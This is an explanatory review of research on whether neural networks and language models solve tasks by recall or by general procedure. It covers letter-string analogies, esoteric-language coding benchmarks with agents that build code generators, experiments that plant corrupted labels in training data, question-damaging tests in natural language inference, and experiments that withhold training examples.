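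Two details of Lewis and Mitchell's study are evidence against the explanation that the models failed because they count badly. As a comprehension check, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came just before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and they were generally accurate. The simplest problems also used a step of one, so a model that can name the next letter hardly needs to count to solve them. It might still fail to look up the letter and work out the rule together in a single answer given without explanation, but that is a broader weakness than bad counting.

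The other finding comes from a different puzzle, a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell left blank. GPT-4 scored 81.0% when the blank was in its usual place at the bottom right and 47.7% when Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random cell. People's scores did not fall. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, so neither unfamiliar characters nor counting along an alphabet explains the drop. When the blank is in the last cell, a model can answer by continuing the text, which may be why moving it lowered the score so much. Trouble with counting is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the letter-string failures, but not for all the failures on altered versions of these tests.

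The human comparison is also less firm than either side suggested. Hodel and West had described their own students' performance as high, but when Webb and colleagues reused their two-step problems, online participants averaged only 51.5%. Human performance on this task depends a good deal on who took part, and perhaps on how the researchers introduced the alphabet.

### The same puzzles in November 2026

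The claim that language models cannot do these problems no longer holds for newer models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 600 problems at each step size, all using the same scrambled alphabet.

| Model | Step of one (%) | Step of two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
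| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

GPT-5.4 made 5 errors in the first 600 problems and 16 in the second. Long and colleagues describe no code execution in their tests, so it seems that a model can now track positions well enough in its own written reasoning. On the one-step problems, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at low reasoning effort and ten points higher at high effort. The network and its training data were the same at both settings, so the gain cannot come from a difference in what the model had stored. In the MemoReason experiments with invented names, however, more reasoning effort did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Extra steps probably help most when the altered task is hard because it needs more steps.

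GLM-5.3 scored 29.50%, well below the human baseline of 51.5%. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, where GLM-5.3 might also have done badly, so its score doesn't show that it has memorized that alphabet and lacks the general rule. They also ran every model except GPT-5.4 at its provider's default settings, so the models did not have equal amounts of computation, although GLM-5.3 was the slowest of the five.

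Ambiguity may also have lowered the scores. The models most often struggled with repairing a sequence. When the step was two, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of these problems and GLM-5.3 solved 7%. The researchers accepted only the intended answer, but GPT-4's errors on the same type of problem mostly followed a valid alternative rule, and some of these models' errors may have too.

The high scores don't fully settle the question the other way either. The scrambled-alphabet problems had been online for more than two years, and a single alphabet gives a model only one new order to learn. Testing GPT-5.4 on a new alphabet would be an easy way to find out whether its accuracy depends on this one.

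### From Python to Brainfuck

The second dispute concerns programming. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short exercises, such as adding two integers or counting the primes up to a given number, and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages. Programmers invent such languages as jokes or curiosities. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. A Shakespeare program reads like a play, and a Befunge-98 program is a grid in which execution can run in any of four directions. Leading models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but 0 to 11% of them in the esoteric languages, even though the prompt included documentation. In those languages, they solved essentially none of the problems beyond the easiest quarter.

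This design is like changing the base in addition, because the algorithm for counting primes is the same in every programming language. Sharma and Chopra chose these languages because Python has from 340 to more than 60,000 times as many projects as they do on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They also reasoned that no company would have a commercial reason to train models for them. Showing a model three solved examples raised its score by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

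Sharma and Chopra answered the objection that the languages are simply hard by arguing that models which solve olympiad mathematics don't usually fail badly on hard problems. But olympiad problems and Brainfuck are hard in different ways. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, no variables and no named functions. Its memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, with a pointer that moves left or right. Input arrives as character codes, so the programmer has to convert 49 followed by 50 into the number 12. A person who knew the language perfectly would still find adding two integers laborious, and they report no human scores for comparison.

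Their figures also suggest that scarcity isn't the whole explanation. GitHub has 2,028 projects tagged as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace and 86 as Befunge-98. The models did best in Befunge-98, the rarest of the three, and scored zero in Whitespace. Most Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs ran, though many did the wrong thing. But nearly every Whitespace program failed before it started, because the models included visible characters even when told to use none.

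Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they cannot see the models' training data, and that proving that scarcity is the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as training models on different amounts of an invented mini-language. Training models without any code is a more drastic version of this idea and belongs with the experiments that withhold training examples.

### Agents that wrote their own translators

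The models in that study had to write the target program themselves. Some methods let them revise it after seeing the interpreter's output, for at most five rounds. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same 80 problems to coding agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Here, an agent is a model that can edit files, run programs and keep its work from one problem to the next. Each agent could test its programs without limit and submit three attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved only if one attempt passed all six hidden tests. The researchers left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was too slow.

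| Agent | Whitespace (%) | Shakespeare (%) | Befunge-98 (%) | Brainfuck (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

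"Xhigh" is GPT-5.4's highest reasoning-effort setting. The earlier study used the same setting, but GPT-5.4 scored 0% in Whitespace there and 100% here. The average of 99.7% shows that today's best systems are not confined to languages they have seen a great deal of. That conclusion does not extend to the weaker agents. All six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that OpenAI has abandoned, so their results in familiar languages did little to predict how widely their scores would differ here.

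The logs show that the best agents wrote programs to generate their solutions, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. In Brainfuck, for example, Opus 4.6 wrote the first few programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, its hand-written program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests.

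Generating Brainfuck with Python is easier than writing it by hand. The Brainfuck fragment `[->+<]` moves a number one cell to the right. It subtracts 1 from the current cell, steps right, adds 1, steps back, and repeats until the first cell is empty. Moving the number three cells takes `[->>>+<<<]`. Someone writing this by hand must track the pointer and count the arrows every time. A Python function can take the names of two cells, work out the distance and print the right number of arrows. Opus 4.6 wrote such functions for moving, copying and comparing numbers, and stored large numbers as rows of decimal digits. It could then write each new solution using these functions, which printed the Brainfuck code.

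Sharma and colleagues then forbade generators and required the agents to write directly in the target language. The number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The generators did not need to be written in Python. With JavaScript generators, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust generators, they solved 55 and 79, respectively.

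The drop probably overstates the importance of generators, though. To enforce the ban, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, which the agents normally used to run tests as well as generators. The agents therefore lost more than generators, although the researchers write that everything else stayed fixed. A cleaner comparison would have kept the command line and blocked only the programs that print Brainfuck.

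Even with this handicap, the agents did far better than the first study would suggest. GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems without a generator. Only 20 of the 80 are in the easiest group, so at least nine of those it solved were harder than any it had solved before.

### A procedure, or a way back to Python?

On one reading, the agents showed that they had transferable procedures. They worked from a short reference card, learned by experiment how the language behaved, and built tools that worked on dozens of further problems. A generator also has to produce correct Brainfuck, because if its copying function mishandled one cell, every program that used it would fail, however good the surrounding Python was. The agents are unlikely to have recalled tens of thousands of characters of Brainfuck that depend on cell positions they had just chosen.

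The other reading is that the agents avoided the unfamiliar language as much as they could. They solved the problems in Python, where leading models already solve all 80, and used Brainfuck only as an output format. The exercises are standard, so an agent could have recalled the algorithm for finding a greatest common divisor and computed only the translation. Hobbyists have also published programs that compile other languages to Brainfuck, so even the idea of a generator may not have been new to the models.

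The two readings describe different parts of the agents' work. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the agents recalled the algorithms or derived them, since both would produce the same Python. The evidence for a procedure is strong in the translation, which had to work for an unfamiliar machine and on inputs the agent never saw. But the 99.7% does not measure how well GPT-5.4 writes esoteric languages. For Brainfuck, the 29 of 80 is a closer measure, though it is probably somewhat too low.

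Sharma and colleagues also tried to find out what the weaker agents lacked. They first gave three of them written advice, distilled from Opus 4.6's work, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them. This barely changed their results on Brainfuck. The researchers then added a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12 solved problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. Evidently, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could turn an algorithm into Brainfuck once they had the basic operations, and had failed because they could not build those operations reliably. Haiku had difficulty even with the operations supplied, so its original score was not misleading in the same way.

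### Which system, and which demand?

GPT-5.4's results on the same 80 Brainfuck problems depend heavily on what surrounds the model.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Write one answer from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it over up to five rounds of interpreter output | 5 |
| Work as an agent, with generators forbidden | 29 |
| Work as an agent, with generators allowed | 79 |

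The rows come from two studies with different prompts and limits, so the exact differences mean little. Still, some rows support the claim that GPT-5.4 can program in Brainfuck, and others support the claim that it cannot. A claim about recall or procedure should therefore specify whether it describes the network answering at once, the network with room to reason in writing, or the network with its own interpreter and files. Sharma and colleagues say they test agents as people use them. They mention the "extended mind" hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that notes and tools can be part of a thinker's mind, but they use it only as a label for what they saw.

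The last row is the relevant one for predicting what a deployed agent will do. It can mislead about what a network learned from its training text, since a correct answer may depend heavily on the interpreter. More tools did not help every agent, however. When Sharma and colleagues allowed more test runs per problem, Opus 4.6 solved more problems, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom.

Removing an auxiliary demand is fair only if the solver still has to do the thing under test. In the letter-string problems, code could show that a letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, but GPT-4 still had to see that this was the rule and apply it to another string. In the Brainfuck problems, the generator did most of the writing in an unfamiliar language, which was what Sharma and Chopra had set out to test. The Whitespace problems fall somewhere between. Before its first problem, Opus 4.6 wrote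 an 84-line program that turned readable instructions such as "push" and "add" into spaces and tabs. It still had to choose the right instructions. The program only saved it from typing invisible characters, which few people would call a test of reasoning.

The objection can also be abused, because a defender could call some step in almost any failure auxiliary after the fact. It is more convincing when someone measures the suspected step separately, or supplies only that step and sees the score recover. The helper library comes close to this, since it provided basic operations and no solutions. For the alphabet puzzles, a tester could print each letter's position beside it, forbid code, and ask for only the answer. If counting was the obstacle, a model that failed before should now succeed, and one that still fails was missing something else.

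## Planting wrong answers in the training data

Suppose a training set contains the line "3012 + 2473 = 7143". The true sum is 5485, and the deliberately wrong answer is called a *corrupted label*. If a trained model completes this line with 7143 while adding other numbers correctly, it must have stored something about this example, because no correct method of addition gives 7143. Reproducing a random wrong answer is therefore clearer evidence of memorization than failing in base 9, which can have several causes.

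The planted answer has to be random. "28 + 45 = 63" would be a poor choice because a model that forgets to carry also gets 63. A planted answer also tests memorization only of the example that contains it. A model that has stored the planted answer 7143 may have stored the correct sums in its training data too, or it may compute them, so experimenters also need to test it on sums it has never seen.

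### Networks that fit pure noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned the random labels for 100% of its training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% on the training images and 85.75% on new ones. Another network learned 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories.

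A network can therefore score perfectly on its training data without having learned anything general. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit every label, but they made steadily more errors on new images as the share of random labels grew. At intermediate shares, a single network had memorized the random labels and also learned something that worked on new images.

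It is hard to say what that something was, because there is no exact rule for recognizing a frog, and correct answers on new photographs could come from a collection of heuristics. Arithmetic does have exact rules, and for one kind of arithmetic, researchers also know how a network can carry out the rule internally.

### Addition on a 97-hour clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small networks on this task. In their main example, they trained on half of the 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers (97 × 97) and gave random answers to 35% of that half, about 1,650 pairs. With no measures to discourage memorization, the network reproduced nearly all the random answers and also got nearly all the unseen pairs right.

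The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. For inputs m and n, neuron k adds its weight for m to its weight for n and squares the sum. For each possible answer q, it then multiplies the square by a separate weight and adds the product to q's score. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

A known solution to the task gives each neuron wave-shaped weights with a frequency s and phases a and b:

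- for the first number, cos(2πsm/97 + a)
- for the second number, cos(2πsn/97 + b)
- for the answer, cos(2πsq/97 + a + b)

Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces, among other terms, a wave in m + n. Multiplying that by the third wave cancels the phases and leaves ½ cos(2πs(m + n − q)/97), which is largest when q is the correct answer. The other terms keep their random phases and average out over many neurons. The remaining waves have different frequencies and all peak together only at the correct answer. Nothing in this solution is specific to any particular pair, so it is a procedure.

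Trained networks come close to this solution, so Doshi and colleagues could use it to sort the neurons. They broke each neuron's weights down into 97 frequency components and calculated the *inverse participation ratio*, the sum of the fourth powers of the components' strengths divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1/97 if all the components are equally strong and 1 if only one is nonzero. In the network that had both memorized and generalized, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

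The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time. Deleting the least periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on the corrupted examples, while accuracy on unseen pairs and on the correct training examples stayed high. When they deleted the most periodic neurons first, the network kept reproducing the corrupted answers but lost accuracy on unseen pairs.

The network also lost accuracy on the *correct* training examples. If it had stored those answers one by one, as it had stored the wrong ones, it should have kept both. So it was apparently computing most of the correct answers it had been trained on, even though it could have stored them.

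Doshi and colleagues also tried *regularization*, which discourages a network from fitting every detail of its training data. One form, weight decay, shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. When 35% of the labels were corrupted, the strength of the weight decay determined the outcome.

| Weight decay | Answers to corrupted training pairs | Answers to unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly always the planted answer | Nearly always right |
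| 5 | A mixture of planted and true answers | Nearly always right |
| 15 | Nearly always the true answer | Nearly always right |
| 20 | No better than chance | No better than chance, after a period of success |

At a strength of 15, the network scored about 65% on its training data and close to 100% on data it had never seen, because it gave the right answers even where the training data had planted wrong ones. Almost no low-ratio neurons remained. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. The periodic solution can tolerate dropout because 500 neurons share about 49 distinct frequencies, so when one neuron is switched off, others with the same frequency can still do its job. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their contribution.

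Experimenters should therefore be careful about what they conclude when a network doesn't reproduce a planted answer, because the same network trained on the same data may or may not reproduce it depending on one training setting. With very few training pairs or a very large share of wrong answers, the networks memorized everything and did no better than chance on unseen pairs.

### A procedure hidden behind the noise

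Not every network has the two distinct and independent sub-networks of neurons that Doshi and colleagues describe. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used a 113-hour clock and up to 4,097 neurons, and corrupted as many as 80% of the training labels. At 80%, correct answers covered only about a tenth of all possible pairs. The networks fitted the wrong answers and did badly on unseen pairs, so they seemed not to have learned the rule.

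Liu and Lu then filtered the weights by finding the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, keeping that frequency in all three sets of weights, and removing everything else. The filtered network got nearly all the unseen pairs right. The removed parts could still reproduce much of the noise but were of little use on unseen pairs.

The filter relies on knowing that the solution is made of waves, as Liu and Lu acknowledge, but it leaves the phases as training set them. The solution works only if each neuron's two input phases add up to its output phase, and in the trained networks they approximately did. The filter could not have created this relationship, so the network must have already learned most of the procedure, and the exceptions it then stored must have masked it.

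Deleting whole neurons helped much less than filtering, even when Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by the same periodicity measure that Doshi and colleagues used. Many neurons evidently carried both part of the procedure and part of the noise. The two studies used different activation functions (the operation each neuron applies to its summed input) and different amounts of noise, which may explain why the neurons separated cleanly only in the study by Doshi and colleagues.

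A network like this is hard to classify because it contains a computation that would be right on nearly every pair, yet it often answers unseen pairs incorrectly. A tester who saw only its answers would conclude that it had memorized its training data and learned little else.

### Four-digit sums

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, from scratch on ordinary addition. The numbers ranged from 1000 to 4999, which gives 16 million ordered pairs. They trained on 40,000 of these pairs, or 0.25%, and held back another 10,000 for testing. In the main experiment, 2,000 of the training sums (5%) had wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the true sum in every digit, so the network could not get any digit of it by adding correctly.

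Du and colleagues tracked accuracy during training on the correct training sums, the unseen sums, and the 2,000 corrupted examples. They scored the corrupted examples against both the planted answers and the true sums, which gave four accuracy curves.

By step 4,000, the network was giving the true answer to almost all the corrupted examples, and this curve closely followed the one for unseen sums. After step 5,000, accuracy against the true sums fell and accuracy against the planted answers rose. When training ended at step 12,000, the network was nearly perfect on the correct training sums, the unseen sums and the planted answers. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two answers to 3012 + 2473, calling 7143 the clean label.)

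By step 4,000 the network had gone through its training data about 200 times. Each pass pushed it toward 7143 as the answer to that sum, but it still answered 5485, as if it had added. It cannot have been recalling 5485, because its training data never gave that as the answer.

The network could, however, have been relying on a similar sum from its training data. Du and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer. The training set contained one in 400 pairs of numbers, so a 20-by-20 block of neighboring pairs contains one training sum on average, and neighboring sums nearly always begin with the same digit. A network that copied the first digit of the nearest memorized sum would do almost as well as one that could add.

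In another test from the same study, which addresses this worry, Du and colleagues gave the fully trained network the problem from a corrupted example followed by the correct first digit, as in "3012 + 2473 = 5". The network supplied the remaining digits of the true sum almost perfectly. Copying from a neighboring sum cannot explain this, because the last digit would usually be wrong. The network could still work out the right answer after storing a wrong one, if it was given the first digit.

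Networks do not always learn the rule before the exceptions. In grokking, they memorize long before they generalize, as Du and colleagues point out. Liu and Lu found that in the earliest stage of training their networks fitted corrupted labels slightly faster than correct ones. They attribute this to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set and the smaller corrupted group can get a stronger push per example. They report the same effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the evidence is weak. After the first pass, the network matched 10.87% of the corrupted labels and 2.86% of the correct ones, and guessing among ten digits would match about 10%. By the second pass, it matched a much larger share of the correct labels than of the corrupted ones.

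### What becomes of the correct sum

A network that has learned to answer 7143 might skip the addition for that input and retrieve the stored answer, or it might do the addition and then overwrite the result. To distinguish these possibilities, Du and colleagues used the *logit lens*, a technique that converts the network's internal state after an intermediate layer directly into an answer, skipping the later layers.

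At layer 2, this readout gave the true first digit for about 50% of the corrupted examples and the planted digit for about 10%. One layer later, at the output, it gave the true digit for about 0% and the planted digit for about 100%. The network therefore seems to work toward the correct sum first and replace it at the end. Du and colleagues found the same two stages when they trained a larger transformer from scratch on the same task, using the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture.

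Adding the two thousands digits and ignoring any carry gives the correct first digit for almost exactly half of all pairs, so the 50% figure may mean only that the network has applied this heuristic by layer 2. The readout is good evidence that the network still does some of the normal computation, but not that it finishes the sum before discarding it.

To see how the replacement happens, Du and colleagues also compared the final network with a copy saved at step 1,000, when the network still gave the true answer to nearly all the corrupted examples. For the training line "3536 + 4028 = 6108", where the true sum is 7564, they identified the neuron that mattered most to the wrong answer. In the early copy, this neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. In the final network it kept roughly that pattern, but its activity for this one input had dropped from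 2.07 to 0.18.

The researchers call this an *outlier heuristic*. The neuron follows a partial rule about the size of the sum, and the network stores the wrong answer by making small exceptions to rules like this one. Groups of such neurons have also been found in pretrained models. When the researchers replaced the activity of such neurons with values from the early copy, support for the planted answers fell sharply and accuracy on unseen sums was 100%. Because each exception is so narrow, the network could store 2,000 errors and still be right nearly everywhere else.

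### Removing a step that recall should not need

Four-digit addition has no single intermediate result that an experimenter can easily delete, so Du and colleagues built a second task about invented relationships. The training text might include the facts that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, followed by the question "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, the network has to identify Drew, the *bridge entity*. In the main experiment, 320 of the 6,400 training questions had a random person as the answer.

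Du and colleagues argue, in slides for a conference talk, that the network must work out who the person in the middle is, such as Drew, even to recall a false answer to one of those 320 questions. In principle it should not need Drew, because it could link the whole question directly to the wrong name.

To test this, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to detect the bridge entity in the network's internal state. They removed the directions that the classifiers relied on, repeating this until detection accuracy fell below 10%, and then let the network continue from the altered state. As expected, the network became worse at answering new questions. It also became somewhat worse at recalling the planted answers, especially when the researchers altered layer 2, but this decline was smaller than the one on new questions.

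As described, each control removed only one direction from the internal state, either a random one or an average over bridge entities. A classifier that tells 20 people apart can use about 20 directions, and the researchers sometimes repeated the removal up to three times. Some of the damage to recall might therefore come from removing more directions, regardless of what they represented. Removing an equal number of random directions would be a fairer comparison.

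Other measurements in the study also suggest that recall and computation use some of the same parts of the network. Du and colleagues found heavy overlap between the connections that mattered for each, and those needed to answer new questions were often a subset of those needed to recall planted answers. In the addition network, disabling the components that read the thousands digits badly damaged correct addition but had a smaller effect on recall. Disabling those that read the hundreds digits hurt recall about as much but had little effect on addition. This makes sense if the network recognizes a corrupted example from many small clues, since a million other pairs share the same thousands digits.

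### Does recall need the computation?

Du and colleagues chose the smallest networks that could both generalize and memorize. One with eight layers but half the width could not store all the planted answers. The sharing they found may therefore be partly due to limited capacity, and a larger network might store its exceptions separately. Liu and Lu found evidence for both separate and shared storage. In their widest networks, they could choose one set of neurons that did best on new pairs and a separate set that reproduced the noise. But even in these networks, filtering every neuron recovered the rule much better than choosing the best ones did.

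Experiments on images suggest that general information survives memorization outside arithmetic too. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained image networks on partly shuffled labels, then used the same faulty labels to build new classifiers from the networks' hidden layers. For most networks, a classifier built on at least one of the layers did better on new images than the network itself. As the network's accuracy fell during training, the best of these classifiers lost much less accuracy. But the classifiers were well above chance even before the network was trained, so some of their accuracy comes from the images and the classifier, not from what the network learned.

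In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues study labels that human annotators got wrong. They took image networks that had fitted 99 to 100% of their wrong labels and calculated how each training example would change the network's parameters. Fitting a wrong label makes this change smaller, but its pattern still resembles the pattern for the image's true class. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which annotators had mislabeled 40.2% of the images, a score based on the pattern ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one 94 to 96% of the time, compared with 73 to 76% for the size of the network's error on each example. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they had general features before they were trained on these wrong labels.

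A single example, then, may not fit clearly into either recall or procedure. The output 7143 is recall, since only that training line could have produced it, but the network seems to reach it by starting the addition and changing the result. A *correct* training sum is even harder to classify, because a stored answer and a computed one would agree and could reinforce each other. Deleting neurons, as Doshi and colleagues did, can show which contribution matters more across thousands of examples, but it is much less informative about a single one.

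We also don't know how far these findings apply to large language models. Du and colleagues trained each small network only on data for one narrow task, and the networks answered without writing out any steps. They corrupted at most 10% of the labels and expect generalization to collapse eventually if more are corrupted. A pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of arithmetic, both right and wrong, so it may store a new error quite differently.

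### Wrong answers that give away the right ones

Another difficulty with planting errors in a pretrained model's further training is that the model may get better at the task anyway. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used puzzles in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. They switched the role of at least one randomly chosen person in each correct solution, so that every training answer was wrong. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, still got better at solving new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, improved when half or fewer of the answers were wrong.

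Xie and colleagues conclude that Llama3-8B's improvement cannot have come from pure memorization, since there were no correct answers to memorize. They also note that a wrong answer to a puzzle about five people can be right about four of them. The planted answers therefore still carried information about the true ones. If the number of reversals was equally likely to be anything from one to five, three of the five roles were wrong on average, so this information was hard to use. Llama3-8B may also have improved partly by adapting to the format.

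A corrupted label should be statistically independent of the true one, or close to it, to be a clean marker of memorization. Doshi and colleagues drew their corrupted answers at random from all 97 possibilities, which meets this standard. Du and colleagues came close, since knowing that 7143 is wrong in every digit reveals very little about the correct answer, 5485. Human mistakes are less independent of the truth because people tend to confuse things that look alike. A network that calls a maple an oak may have memorized a wrong label, or it may have trouble telling trees apart. On a version of CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 categories, Li and colleagues' method found 54% of the wrong labels that placed an image in an unrelated group of categories but only 28% of those that named a similar category.

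### Damaging the question instead

Few researchers outside the leading laboratories can plant random errors in the pretraining data of a large model. (Inserting false facts into natural text on a smaller scale is a separate line of work.) An experimenter with a finished model can instead remove information from the question until no correct procedure could answer it. If the model still answers correctly, it must be relying on recall or a heuristic.

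Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, applied this idea to eight language models in November 2026. Their main task was natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers deleted all the nouns, among other kinds of damage, and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

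R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (undamaged score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model that scored 90% on intact questions and 73% on damaged ones would have an R of 70.

On MNLI, a widely used benchmark, the models that answered directly kept 36 to 70% of their advantage when the nouns were removed. On ANLI, whose questions people wrote to defeat strong models, they kept only 14 to 29%. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, because MNLI is old and easy to find online, and a model might recognize a familiar question even without its nouns. But MNLI's hypotheses also contain clues to the answers. Words such as "not" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model can often guess the answer without the premise.

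Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first searched public training data for the questions' text. Models did no better on damaged questions whose premises appeared there. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and the average difference was −0.8 points. This is limited evidence against recall because the search rarely found the hypotheses, and a premise without its hypothesis and label doesn't give a model an answer to recall.

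Their better evidence comes from 368 new questions, which they built from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. Of these, 168 imitated MNLI's style, including its clues, and 148 avoided the best-known clues. The models got 93 to 100% of both kinds right when the questions were intact. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style questions (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way.

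Recall cannot explain a pattern on questions that did not exist when the models were trained. The result is consistent with the models using a heuristic based on the wording of the hypothesis. Some models may also have memorized parts of MNLI, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note for the closed models, whose training data they could not search. The result also does not show that the models depend on the heuristic when the question is intact, since they correctly answered 93 to 98% of the intact questions that lacked the usual clues.

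Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons in writing before it answers, kept about as much of its advantage on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). This could mean that written reasoning makes a model less dependent on such clues, but the result comes from one model on 400 questions per benchmark. On the new questions, though, Grok too did better without nouns when the MNLI-style clues were present.

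## Withholding examples from training

Withholding examples from training can show that a model didn't need direct examples to perform a task. The experimenter removes every example of a skill or pattern from the training data, trains a model on the rest, and tests it on what was removed. If the model succeeds, it cannot have retrieved a direct example, because the training data contained none. Researchers usually also train a second model on the full data and keep everything else the same. The difference in performance between these *matched models* measures how much the direct examples contributed.

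Failure on the withheld examples is much weaker evidence than success, because a model may need those examples to learn a general procedure as well as to memorize answers. Success can also mislead if the filter missed some examples or left something very similar in the training data.

### One missing combination

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) reduces the idea to four objects, borrowing from psychologists who study how people learn categories. The learner sees three of the objects with made-up names and has to name the fourth.

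| Object | In training? | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Purple circle | Yes | fep |
| Purple diamond | Yes | fep |
| Green diamond | Yes | dax |
| Green circle | No | Rule-follower: dax. Precedent-follower: dax or fep, equally often |

Color alone is enough to classify the three training objects, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule calls the green circle a dax. A learner that goes by resemblance to past cases has equal reason to call it a dax or a fep, because it has the color of the dax and the shape of a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues call this *partial exposure* because the learner has seen circles, but only purple ones.

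A preference for one feature can easily break a tie. A learner that notices shape more readily than color will lean toward fep, whether or not it relies on rules. The researchers measured such preferences by leaving out the purple diamond, so that color and shape predicted the name equally well. In another version they left out the purple circle instead, so the learner has seen no circles and either strategy leads to dax. They measured reliance on precedent by subtracting the accuracy under partial exposure from the accuracy in this last version.

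They then replaced color with the sentiment of a film review, and shape with whether the review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in good and bad reviews. A small network trained only on reviews without the word classified 84% of the withheld kind correctly. The researchers next used training data in which half the reviews of one sentiment contained the word and none of the other sentiment did. Accuracy on reviews that combined the word with the other sentiment fell to 30.1%, even though the new training reviews fit the rule the network could already learn without them. Accuracy fell below 50% because the network learned to use the word more easily than the sentiment. When the two were equally predictive, it scored only 19.7%.

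Letting the word into only one kind of review also makes it correlate with sentiment, but in tests on points in a plane and on photographs of faces, the damage came from the particular pattern of seen and unseen combinations. Other mixtures of examples with an equally strong correlation did much less damage or none.

The partial-exposure test checks whether a learner relies on one relevant feature or mixes in others. This is a narrower question than whether an answer came from memory, and the results don't show that the network was recalling reviews. A network can use the heuristic that "film" signals a bad review on thousands of reviews without storing any of them.

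The result also depends on how the learner got its information. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the test on transformers, with strings of numbers in place of colors and shapes so that neither feature was easier to notice. When the network learned the three combinations during training, it applied the rule to the missing one every time. When it met them only in its prompt, it split evenly between the two names. (The prompts also contained a third name, so the even split was not blind guessing.)

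A language model with 70 billion parameters, given color words, shape words and nonsense names in its prompt, tended to apply the rule. A model with 1 billion parameters relied on resemblance to examples, like the networks trained on number strings. Chan and colleagues also got a small network to follow rules from its prompt by training it on sequences that required them. A small model's failure on a missing combination is therefore weak evidence of how a larger or differently trained model will perform.

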